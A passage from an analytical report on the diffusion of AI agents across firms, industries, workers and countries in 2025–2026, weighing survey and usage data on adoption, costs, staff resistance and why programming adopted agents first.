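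They also distrust headline figures for adoption. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, which suggests it spread faster than the personal computer, but the same research estimated that people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Anthropic, by contrast, has published figures that show AI spreading faster than earlier technologies. Its September 2025 *Economic Index* report states that the share of American employees who use AI at work doubled from 20% to 40% in two years, and that the internet took about five years to spread as far. Electricity took more than 30 years to get from cities to farm households. In January 2026 the company estimated that use of Claude per person could even out across American states within two to five years, about ten times as fast as important twentieth-century technologies.

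The January estimate is a projection years ahead based on a few months of data from one company's product. It also concerns differences between states, which could disappear while use was still light everywhere. And AI spreads quickly partly because people already have the internet.

Manuelli and Seshadri cite a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their final level of adoption. In the formula for hybrid corn, that means a *b* of about 0.15 to 0.29. The growth in Codex's weekly users between January and August 2026 would require a *b* above 5. But nobody knows where the number of users will level off, and early growth is almost no help in predicting it.

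Revenue is stronger evidence of use. Claude Code's sales grew more than tenfold in about seven months, so customers who pay by the token must have given it much more work. Narayanan and Kapoor found this kind of use missing in 2024. So far the evidence is strongest for programming, where agents resemble hybrid corn because a programmer can try one on a small job and see the result without changing the rest of her routine. An insurer that wants agents to settle claims is closer to AT&T because it has to rearrange the work around them. I expect that to cause years of delay, even with an excellent model.

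High stakes don't always cause such a delay. Share trading could ruin a firm in an hour, but firms still automated it within a few years because any that waited lost the business to faster rivals. Doctors and hospitals face less of that pressure, and their regulators and patients can refuse automation.

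## Which firms adopt agents first

Surveys from 2026 give very different figures for how many firms use agents. The business news and research company PYMNTS reported in November that 89% of large American companies use them (*51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*). The consultancy Deloitte reported in August that 15% of the American organisations it surveyed had agents working together at scale across many functions. Fortune reported in December that the U.S. Census Bureau's figure for firms using AI of any kind was 17 to 20% until May and has since reached about a quarter.

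McKinsey asks whether organisations are "scaling" agents, which is the stage after experiments and pilots. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40% of its large organisations had reached that stage in at least one part of the business. Most of the disagreement comes from whom the surveys asked and what they counted:

| Survey | Publisher | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
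|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Government agency | A representative sample of US businesses | AI in any business function | 17–20%, later about 25% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Consultancy that advises on AI | 1,719 people at all levels, worldwide | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% of large organisations, 22% of smaller ones |
| PYMNTS | News and research company | Large US companies | Any use of agents | 89% |
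| Deloitte | Consultancy that advises on AI | 501 US leaders who work on agent projects | Coordinated agents across many functions | 15% |

Deloitte surveyed only organisations that were already at least piloting agents, so the share among all American firms must be well below 15%. PYMNTS's figure includes some very light use. In the same study, 78% of companies would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval. Software that only reads a directory wouldn't meet Staufer and colleagues' definition of an agent.

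PwC, which sells advice on AI, found in May 2025 that 79% of the 300 senior executives it surveyed said their companies were adopting agents. It added that many employees were only using agent features in business software they already had. A firm can therefore count as an adopter because its supplier added agent features to that software.

Surveys agree more closely on more demanding uses of agents. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* puts the share of organisations using agents across several teams or functions at 16%, close to Deloitte's 15% and PYMNTS's 20%. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the three surveys asked different questions, but it suggests that even among large, interested firms, only a minority have given agents much responsibility.

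### Large companies and start-ups

Large firms lead on nearly every measure. In Census data reported by Your AI Reference (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer. Between December and May, use barely changed among firms with fewer than 20 workers. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg) shows the same steady rise with firm size in data up to August.

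The gap between large and smaller organisations is growing for agents. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, among organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at about 22%. But the share of large organisations with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, so most of the growth came from companies that had already been experimenting with agents.

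Large firms can spread the set-up cost over more tasks, as the cost model predicts. They also have more departments, and so more chances to count as adopters. Suppose every department has a 5% chance of scaling agents, whatever the size of its company. The chance that at least one department does so is then 23% in a company with five departments and 40% in a company with ten. Those figures nearly match McKinsey's, even though the example gives large companies no advantage.

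Real departments influence each other, so the example can't show how much of large organisations' lead is an illusion. Some of it is probably real, because 54% of large organisations are scaling some form of AI across the whole company, compared with a third of smaller ones, and a single keen department couldn't produce that result.

Software start-ups are an exception to the pattern. They took up coding agents early, but they are a small part of the smallest size group, which also includes restaurants, shops and builders. Like a freelance programmer, a start-up that mainly writes code needs almost no set-up, and the founder who pays for the agent may also check its work. A bank's programmers might have the same tasks but need approval from several departments before they can start.

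Start-ups can also use agents more intensively than large companies that have rolled them out more widely. Six start-ups built around AI told Anthropic's researchers that without AI they would need four times as many employees on average, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). Nobody can verify this hypothetical estimate, and the founders have reason to impress investors. Still, large firms rarely depend on AI to that extent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of the firms using AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

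### Industries and departments

The information sector, which includes software and publishing, had the highest rate of AI use in the Census data at 39.7%, about twice the national rate. Finance and insurance followed at 33.9%. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was 50 to 60%. Wholesalers were below the national average, and many small and midsize distributors were still at an early stage, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026).

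Technology companies lead in agents too, mostly because of programming. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of respondents in technology said their organisations were scaling agents in software engineering, compared with 10% across all industries. The technology figure was 24% a year earlier, according to McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. Other industries start with work closer to their main business, with retailers and makers of consumer goods using agents most in marketing and sales, and advanced manufacturers using them in supply chains and production.

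Agents also seem to enter firms through different departments from other AI. American firms that use AI do so most often in sales and marketing (52%), followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). McKinsey finds that agents are most common in IT (12%), just ahead of knowledge management, and least common in manufacturing (3%). The surveys cover different populations, but access to company systems could plausibly explain the contrast. An agent needs that access, which the IT department already controls, whereas anyone in marketing can ask a chatbot for a draft.

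### Extra output and lower costs

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking company. They classified nearly 300 uses of AI by what each company gained. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), 55% of the uses raised output, 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Inc. Russia reports that another 19% had no clear effect. In about a quarter of those cases, checking the AI's work used up all the time it had saved.

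According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, about half of the gains in output came from doing existing work faster, and the rest came from better products or new services. One dental office used an agent to answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. The agent replaced nobody, because the office had never paid for a night receptionist.

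Firms also find it easier to use extra output than to turn saved time into lower costs. If an agent saves each of ten employees four hours a week, payroll stays the same until the firm employs one fewer person. Only two of the 58 companies said AI had eliminated a role and put someone out of work. About two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and one interviewee described buying tokens instead of hiring.

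Nine companies cut back on contractors, such as outside programmers, lawyers and customer-service staff. One financial company stopped using well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. Contract work suits agents because the firm has already separated the task from its other work and written down what it wants. Ending a contract is also easier than dismissing an employee. Outsourced work may therefore be among the first that firms delegate to agents, and surveys of a firm's own employees will miss the effect on contractors.

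The Census research also found that AI-related job cuts were rare, occurring at 2% of firms. Two-thirds of users said AI only helped people with their tasks. But firms that used AI in more functions, or spent more on it, were more likely to have cut jobs. So the 2% figure may be low because most firms used AI lightly in early 2026.

Anthropic's sample is a less reliable guide to how well AI pays. All 58 companies were customers when the researchers spoke to them, and TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* points out that the study leaves out companies that tried Claude and quit. Their absence could matter a great deal, because more than a quarter of the Spanish manufacturers that began using robots later stopped. The 58 companies also judged their own gains, mostly without financial records. The report's evidence on obstacles is more convincing, since Anthropic has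 no commercial reason to exaggerate how hard its product is to use.

### Orders to use AI

Many firms adopt agents because their leaders are afraid of falling behind. A manager at a life-sciences company told Deloitte that without agents the company might become "irrelevant in the market" in five or ten years. Nearly two-thirds of the leaders in Deloitte's survey said they were re-evaluating their business model because of agents.

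PYMNTS's figures could add to that fear. Of the companies that used AI most, 24% reported annual revenue growth above 15%, twice the share among those that used it least. PYMNTS warns that this doesn't show AI caused the growth. A fast-growing company has more money for agents and more unfinished work to give them, so it might well adopt them first even if they did nothing for its sales.

Executives who order employees to use AI may have little experience with it. *Managing the AI mandate upward* (Indig and Johnson, 2026) cites research in which 69% of senior executives said they used AI for less than an hour a week. Johnson describes a marketing leader who planned to replace purchased software with an internal AI tool, although the two did completely different jobs.

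Usage targets have a similar weakness. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, argues in ITPro's *You have to run an excellent ground game* that most employees aren't hostile to AI and just want to get their work done. He found it hard to order even 1% of a large workforce into using AI often, and suggests relying on people who already use it by choice. Five of the 58 companies in Anthropic's study had gone much further than targets and pushed out employees who refused to use AI.

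### Experts who have to automate their own work

Building an agent to handle a whole process requires help from the people who run that process now. They know which exceptions matter, which customer records are wrong and what a bad result looks like. They also have the most to lose if the agent works, and one of Anthropic's interviewees compared building such a system to digging one's own grave.

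One company wanted to double the output of its expert reviewers by automating approvals. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards if they complied. Another company dropped an agent it had already deployed because employees objected. Anthropic warns that such resistance leads to "abandoned or fragile automations".

Managers and experts may also disagree about how much checking is necessary. A third company hoped AI would let it avoid 90% of the hiring it had planned for processing applications. Its employees kept spending more than ten minutes on some applications, though managers thought two minutes was enough. The employees may have feared for their jobs, or some errors may take more than two minutes to find. The company could find out by having an independent reviewer recheck a sample of quick and slow decisions. Without such a test, it might mistake careful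 review for resistance and remove it.

Interviewees made 49 mentions of the amount of AI output they had to check, 43 of resistance from staff, and 42 of the need for expert checks and testing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking is a bottleneck even for firms enthusiastic about AI, including Anthropic.

### Experiments by employees

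Other companies gave employees access to AI and waited for them to find uses for it. Employees mostly used it for single tasks, which brought modest gains. They had good reason to automate tasks they disliked, but few had the authority to change a process that involved several departments.

Some employees built useful internal tools. For example, a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed built software to monitor how fast a liquid passed through a filter. Interviewees described 100 such tools in detail, of which 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced software the company used to buy. But somebody has to maintain each tool after its maker moves on. The operations director of a large law firm worked out the full cost of building a recruitment dashboard this way and dropped the idea.

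Employees may also hide how much time AI saves them. One executive complained that staff wouldn't report the savings because they wanted to spend ten free hours a week walking their dogs. An employee who reports those hours can expect more work, or possibly a smaller team next year. Only 1% of the uses in Anthropic's study gave anyone more rest. Some managers respond by monitoring staff more closely, and one department head reviews each person's hourly output every morning. That gives employees another reason to hide a good method, so the firm may never learn which of its tasks an agent can do.

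Heavy users can also create extra work for colleagues. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions sent to the IT department. Suppose the sender saves 30 minutes and four colleagues each spend ten minutes working out what the document means. The sender is right to feel more productive, but the firm has lost ten minutes overall. Surveys of self-reported productivity would count this as a success. This may partly explain why 80% of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive, while only 37% saw any effect on their organisation's operating profit.

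The companies that gained most in Anthropic's study reorganised work around AI. They made one person or a small team responsible for a whole process and moved people to tasks that AI still does badly, such as dealing with customers. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of "high performers", which credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit, had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of other organisations. The survey included only 92 high performers, though, and firms with large profits can better afford a redesign.

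### Token bills and spending caps

About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. The share was 25% in technology, the industry that uses agents most, and 12% in consumer goods and retail. High performers were about three times as likely as other organisations to report that costs had limited their use of coding agents. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, says that token prices have fallen but firms' token use has risen faster.

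A firm can keep its bill predictable by capping what each employee spends, but the best cap is hard to choose. Suppose a programmer has $500 a month for tokens and gives an agent coding tasks that cost $21.50 each, as in the 40-step example. The budget covers 23 tasks. If the next task is the software fix from the cost model, a strict cap would block the $21.50 expense even though the agent would still save the firm about $236 after tokens, review and mistakes.

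A spending cap makes more sense if the firm can't tell useful tasks from wasteful ones. An employee who has to meet a usage target has a reason to run an agent on work nobody needs, and the cap limits that waste. A better solution is to compare the token bill with finished work that the firm wanted, which is easier for software fixes than for market research.

Many organisations also struggle to balance spending on workers and tokens, according to Deloitte. Half of the leaders it surveyed said they were investing too little in preparing their workforce for agents. This could cost them more in the long run if employees never learn to give an agent clear instructions or spot its mistakes. Still, 60% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year.

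### Health care and banking

The leaders Deloitte surveyed named three main obstacles to wider use of agents. Of these leaders, 72% lacked a unified set of data that agents could reach, 70% felt unable to trust and govern agents, and 67% cited the cost and difficulty of connecting them to existing systems. All three obstacles are especially serious in health care.

Suppose a patient asks for an urgent appointment and wants to know her share of the cost. One agent looks for a free slot at nearby clinics, another finds the terms of her insurance, and a third combines the answers. Each clinic may keep its calendar in a different program, and some of these programs are too old to accept requests from other software. The insurance details are in yet another system, and the agents must confirm that both records belong to the same patient. They also mustn't reveal her medical history to a system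 that only needs her postcode.

A health-care organisation that Deloitte interviewed is building a shared layer of software to handle such requests. It removes private details, applies the organisation's rules and lets staff see what the agents have exchanged. The layer is expensive and has to be built before the first agent can do anything, but later agents can use it too. An organisation that adopts agents late for this reason might then expand their use quickly.

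Many organisations can't wait that long for a return. An AI architect at a health-care company told Deloitte that redesigning processes was too expensive because the company had to show results within three to six months. The company therefore added agents to its existing processes, much as factory owners once fitted electric motors to their old shafts. Only about a fifth of the organisations in Deloitte's survey considered their processes ready for agents.

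Governance is often unfinished as well. In a separate Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, reported by News Anyway, only 21% said their organisation had a mature system for governing agents. Such a system must define which decisions an agent may make, when a person must step in and who is responsible for the result. A hospital or bank that leaves these questions open could break the law.

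Yet regulated industries aren't always late. Finance ranks second in the Census data, behind the information sector, probably because banks and insurers already keep digital records and have large budgets. Health-care organisations have found uses for agents outside medical decisions, and in 2025, 14% were scaling them in knowledge management. In the 2026 survey, health care was close behind technology in using coding agents to build software it would otherwise have bought, though only 47 health-care respondents answered that question. Regulation may therefore affect what agents are allowed to do more than whether firms use them.

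Executives' forecasts are a poor guide to how long the delays will last. Deloitte found that 31% of executives expected to have redesigned at least half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% within four. Firms can predict their first use of AI fairly well but are worse at predicting reorganisation. According to the Federal Reserve, about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and actual use in June matched those plans. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

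Anthropic's interviewees mentioned limits set by regulators only four times, but this probably understates how much regulation matters. The researchers interviewed only customers, so they would have missed a hospital whose lawyers had refused to let it use Claude. Some of the 42 complaints about expert checks and testing may also describe work that the law requires.

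## Which workers and private users delegate to agents first

Programmers took up agents first and still give them the most work, according to the records of companies that provide agents. Among everyone else, the early users of an agent are often people who already used the product it came with. The providers' systems record every request, which makes their records better evidence than surveys that count a company as a user of agents. Those surveys don't show which employees use agents, and they leave out people who use them at home.

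### Few users, many tokens

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to more than 400 language models and records when a model's response ends by calling a tool. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found that the share of OpenRouter's tokens from such responses rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 76.8% in September 2026. The rest of its traffic grew about fiftyfold over the same period, so agents added to other uses of AI instead of replacing them. In a sample from June to October 2026, coding used about a third of the tokens.

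OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, and its customers are probably more technical than most people. Token share is also a poor measure of how many people use agents, because an average coding request in the sample used 61,000 tokens, while an ordinary request used fewer than 10,000.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenAI employees and contractors, compares use of the company's agent, Codex, with use of its chatbot, ChatGPT. In the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of people with active personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of people on business accounts. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens that personal accounts received from the two products, and 63.3% of those that business accounts received.

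An agent's share of total output can overstate how many workers use it. Codex produced 88.3% of all the output that went to engineers on business accounts, but its average share per engineer was 26.8%. Suppose seven engineers use only ChatGPT and receive one page each, while three use only Codex and receive 20 pages each. Codex's average share per engineer is 30%, but it produces 60 of the 67 pages. An employer who saw only the total would conclude that nearly all its engineers' AI work had moved to agents, even though seven of the ten had never used one.

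The average legal employee got 1.9% of her output from Codex. The number of Codex users who don't write software is now growing faster than the number who do, though it started much smaller.

Claude Code has also spread beyond programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model inferred users' occupations from their files and vocabulary. Software and data workers were the largest group, followed by people in business and finance. Outside software, the number of users grew fastest in management, sales and law.

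These newcomers did almost as well as programmers. In sessions that produced code, software workers had firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, 34% of the time, and other people 29%. Knowing the subject mattered more than working in software. People whom the model rated as novices at the task had firm evidence of success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for those it rated intermediate or better. An accountant who has never programmed can still tell an agent which rules her accounts must follow and notice when it breaks one.

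The link between expertise and success may be weaker than it looks. The ratings of both came from the same transcripts, and one sign of a novice was that Claude often had to correct the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make its user seem less expert.

### Delegation in chat and in agent products

How much people delegate varies with the product they use. Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat application and Cowork, using data from April to June 2026. People who produced a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went through 13 rounds of discussion, while those who used Claude Code typically gave a single instruction. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and some of the difference remained when people used the same model. The product doesn't necessarily cause people to delegate more, because those who want to hand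 over a whole task may choose Claude Code for that reason.

Experience with AI doesn't always lead to more delegation. Anthropic (2026) studied a week of conversations from February 2026 and found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to give Claude a task and let it work alone. They worked on drafts with it step by step, and their success rate on similar tasks was about four percentage points higher. They may have learned how to use Claude well, or people with poor results may have stopped using it. Some experienced users may also have switched to Claude Code for the tasks they delegate.

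Businesses delegate most through Anthropic's programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests to Claude without anyone typing in a chat window. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that people mostly used the API to automate tasks, while just over half of chat conversations involved learning, getting feedback or working on something with Claude. By February the automated share of API use had fallen sharply but was still much higher than in chat.

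Coding has been moving from chat to the API, largely because Claude Code sends its requests that way. Claude Code also splits each job into many small requests, so a count of API requests overstates how many coding jobs people delegate. Sales outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share of API work in three months, as did monitoring financial markets and proposing trades.

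### Private users of a browser agent

Private users are easier to study through Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Yang and colleagues analysed how people used it between its launch on 9 July 2025 and 22 October. Perplexity first offered Comet to subscribers who paid $200 a month and to some people from a waiting list, then to subscribers who paid $20, and on 2 October to everyone.

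| First access | Share of Comet users | Share of people who used the agent | Share of requests to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
| 13 August | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| 2 October | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

Per person, the July group made nine times as many requests to the agent as the October group, largely because it had 15 weeks of access and the October group had less than three. Per week of access, the July group still made more requests, but less than twice as many, so the ninefold gap exaggerates how much more enthusiastic early adopters were.

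The gap between early and later users may be smaller still. Yang and colleagues report that about half of all requests came after 2 October. The October group made 32.7% of the total, which leaves roughly 17% for the two earlier groups in those last three weeks. Per person, the earlier groups and the October group therefore made nearly the same number of requests in that period. This is only an estimate, because the shares are rounded and university students got access in September, but it suggests that early users made more requests overall mostly because they started sooner.

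Workers in digital technology made up 28% of the people who used Comet's agent, more than any other occupation. But they were 26% of all Comet users, so they were hardly more likely than others to try the agent once they had the browser. Programmers might well prefer an agent that works directly with their code. People in marketing and sales were 7% of Comet's users but made over 10% of the requests. They work largely on websites, and LinkedIn alone accounted for 9% of all requests.

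About 55% of requests were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. Yang and colleagues left out business accounts, so these figures don't measure how people divide their use of agents between home and work. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%, followed by summarising research, editing documents and searching for products. The agent could also buy things, but that was not among the ten most common tasks. People often started with travel or entertainment and later used the agent more for work, study and job-hunting.

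### Older customers and women

Early users of general AI tools have tended to be young men. In mid-2026, Anthropic linked the survey answers of roughly 9,700 Claude users to their usage, and only 12% of those users were women. Even after Anthropic adjusted for occupation, the share of sessions in which Claude did the task with little input was about seven percentage points lower for women than for men.

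Customers of Ctrip, a Chinese travel company, show the opposite pattern. Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, studied 31 million people who logged in to Ctrip during two weeks in July 2025. Of these people, 6.1% had used Wendao, the AI assistant in Ctrip's app, at least once. The share was 10.7% among customers aged 50 and over and 4.6% among those under 24. It was 7.1% for women and 6.0% for men, and 12.8% in the Black Diamond loyalty tier compared with 4.7% in the Silver tier.

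Yan and colleagues suggest that Wendao helps most where ordinary search is hard to use. Someone who finds filters and keywords awkward can ask what there is to do in a city, and questions about attractions made up 42% of requests. Among people who used the app equally often, older customers were still four to five percentage points more likely to have used Wendao.

Loyal customers may lead simply because they open the app and see the assistant's icon more often, and because people who joined long ago have had more time to click on it. As with Comet, a count of everyone who has ever tried a tool favours those who have had it longest.

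Wendao is also a chatbot. It answers questions and links to products, but customers make the bookings themselves. A typical message to it was eight characters long. The study is good evidence that people who rarely seek out new AI tools will try one inside an app they already use. We can't tell from it whether they would let an agent spend their money, since asking a question risks nothing.

### Rich countries and poor countries

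Agent use is higher in richer countries. Across the 100 countries with the most users of Comet's agent, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between income per person and the number of agent users per million people, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation with years of education was 0.75. Rich countries also tend to have more educated populations, so these figures can't separate the effects of income and education.

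Anthropic measures the same kind of gap for all Claude use, including chat. Its index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 2% of the use and 1% of the working-age people scores 2. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* lists June 2026 scores of 6.40 for Australia, which ranked first, 1.89 for Uruguay, 0.96 for Brazil and 0.14 for Haiti. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti.

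Total use can hide this difference. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that India ranks second in total use but 101st out of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, where much of the country's IT industry is based, account for over half of Indian use, and 45.2% of the tasks belong to software occupations. Price is one likely barrier, since a $20 monthly subscription costs about 9% of the average Indian income and less than 0.3% of the average American one.

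The gap between countries widened between Anthropic's January and March reports, with the 20 countries that use Claude most per person increasing their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%. American states are becoming more alike in how much they use Claude, but more slowly than Anthropic expected. In January it estimated that they would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, but with three more months of data it revised that to five to nine years.

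### Pay, education and published instructions

Lee and colleagues measured delegation using the instruction files people publish for their agents on GitHub. Each file describes a job, such as checking invoices, and how the agent should do it. The researchers started with 3.8 million files from July 2026 and kept 887,568 after removing those that were unusable, duplicated, not in English or unrelated to work.

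They then compared every file with about 18,000 descriptions of work tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two lists is close to 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Each task's score is its average similarity to all the files, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on the more important tasks.

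Computer programmers had the highest score of 748 occupations, at 0.191, just ahead of software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons had the lowest, at 0.041. Scores were higher where existing AI tools could do more of the work, and this alone accounted for 44% of the variation. Scores were much less closely related to how often people in those occupations used Claude. Writing instructions takes effort, so people may do it only for tasks that an agent can handle reliably.

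An influential study from before language models did not predict which occupations would score highest on the researchers' index. They compared the occupations the study rated most at risk from automation with the half that scored highest on the index. Of the occupations on at least one list, only a third were on both, about what chance would produce if each list held half of all occupations.

Better-paid occupations generally scored higher. Among occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, those that paid twice as much scored about 0.025 higher, a large difference given that the middle half of all occupations scored between 0.09 and 0.12. But among occupations that require a master's degree or more, those that paid twice as much scored about 0.013 lower.

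Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. Highly educated professionals may rely on judgement that they can't write down in advance, or they may prefer not to write it down because that would make them easier to replace. Another possible explanation is that some high earners work with their hands. Five of the 20 lowest-scoring occupations are oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists. The researchers allowed for what AI tools can do, but perhaps not well enough to remove the effect of manual work.

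A larger weakness is that the index averages over every file, so it measures how closely a task resembles the typical file on GitHub, where programmers publish the most. A thousand excellent files for tax lawyers would barely raise the lawyers' score. A task can also score higher just because its wording resembles that of the files, even if nobody delegates it to an agent. This might explain why industrial production managers tie with managers of computer systems.

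Public files are a biased sample too. A bank has good reason to keep its instructions for checking loans secret, while a programmer may publish hers to impress an employer. About 53,000 files from a marketplace for users of Manus, another agent, showed similar patterns. But those files were also public, so they can't show what companies keep private. The index is most useful as a guide to what technical early adopters try to automate.

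### Colleagues who already use an agent

Within a single company, coworkers' use of an agent is a better predictor of whether someone tries it than rank, years of service or experience with AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed Microsoft engineers who could use Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. An engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had.

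A 216% increase in the odds raises the chance by less than 216%, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, an engineer with a 5% chance of trying the tool in a given week would have a chance of about 14% in a group where it was popular. The odds were also 82% higher if an engineer's direct manager used the tool.

Colleagues' use of the tool was less strongly linked to whether engineers kept using it. Engineers in the same groups where the tool was popular had 66% higher odds of continuing, which would raise a 50% chance to about 62%. Compared with engineers who had proposed no code changes before the rollout, those who had proposed at least two per week had 34% higher odds of trying the tool and 31% higher odds of continuing to use it. Seniority made a small difference, and years at the company made almost none.

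This fits the account of diffusion where people learn about a technology from those who have it. A colleague can show an engineer what an agent is good for, but the engineer will keep using it only if it suits her own work. But the figures don't prove that colleagues persuaded anyone. Engineers in the same group do similar work, so a tool that suits one is likely to suit the rest. A senior manager may also have told everyone to try it. Microsoft could separate these explanations by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams first and checking whether their close colleagues in other teams adopt it sooner than other engineers do.

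Murphy-Hill and colleagues also estimate that engineers who started using Copilot CLI or Claude Code in the second week of January merged 24% more code changes into their teams' shared code than they would have without the tools. They based that comparison on the output of engineers who never tried either tool. The likely range is 14.5 to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear sign of fading by the end of April. When they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no gain, which makes it less likely that the adopters' output was already growing faster than that of other engineers.

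Still, people who adopt a tool in its first week probably expect to benefit from it, so later adopters may gain less. Counting merged changes also gives a trivial fix the same weight as a major feature, and an agent may encourage engineers to split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools.

### Why software came first

Johnston and colleagues describe software as a field where AI's results are valuable and "comparatively easy to verify". A programmer can write a test once, for example that a shopping basket with two $10 items must total $20, and the computer can repeat it after every change for almost nothing. Few other workers can check results this way. A lawyer, for example, can't run a test to find out whether a contract will hold up in court.

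Tests also help laboratories build better agents. When a computer can check whether a program works, a laboratory can let a model attempt thousands of programming tasks and reward it for the attempts that pass. Lee and colleagues found that their index was most closely related to a measure of how well each occupation's tasks suit this kind of training. People may therefore have delegated software work first partly because agents became good at it before other kinds of work.

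Programmers can also usually undo an agent's mistakes, because they keep their code in a system such as Git, which stores every saved version. The agent can work on a separate copy, a person can see exactly which lines it changed, and the team can restore the old version if something breaks. An office agent that sends a wrong email can't undo it this way.

The people who build agents are programmers themselves. They notice a fault in a coding agent when it spoils their own work, and they can fix it without asking anyone what went wrong. To improve an agent for insurance claims, they first have to learn from claims staff what a good decision looks like. Programmers are also well paid and already work with text files and commands that an agent can use directly. Because software combines all these advantages, usage data can't show how much each contributed to early adoption.

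Automatic tests seem to matter less than they did. Data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, even though no automatic test can measure whether a report is persuasive. Users may be able to check a short report for their own use just by reading it.

Programmers are also giving agents work that is harder to undo. Over the same seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent running software, which includes installing new versions and changing settings on live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Knight Capital's losses began with this kind of work, and restoring the old code would not have reversed the trades. A programmer who has learned to trust an agent with code she can restore may need to check its work more carefully on a live system.

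## AI companies as the first heavy users of their own agents

Companies that build agents employ many programmers, so they had the same reasons as other software firms to adopt them early. They also get each model before anyone else. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before the company offered it to selected outside organisations. Google also trains some models on its private code, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. It can't release those models to the public, so customers benefit only if Google's engineers use them to build better products.

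An AI company can run agents on its own model for less than its customers pay. The 40-step coding task described earlier would cost a customer $21.50 at list price, while the company pays only for the chips and electricity. This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, as they have been at Anthropic. If a paying customer would otherwise have used the same chips, the company loses a sale, and the task effectively costs it close to the list price.

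Employees of an AI company also know what its models do badly, and much of their work is easy to check. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. They used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. Some did a task themselves when explaining the background to Claude would have taken longer.

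An AI company has another reason to use agents, because their work may improve its next model. If an agent repairs the software that trains models, the next model may be better or arrive sooner, and the company can both sell it and use it internally. An insurer whose agent settles a claim just has one less claim to handle. Using agents can therefore be worthwhile for an AI company even if they save little labour on the task itself.

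But some of this use is compulsory. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin ordered every engineer who works on Gemini, Google's family of models, to use internal agents for complex tasks. Google also ranks teams by how much they use its coding tool. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that the company has let some teams at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, use Anthropic's Claude Code. This suggests that Google's own agents weren't always the best available.

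### How agents help to build their successors

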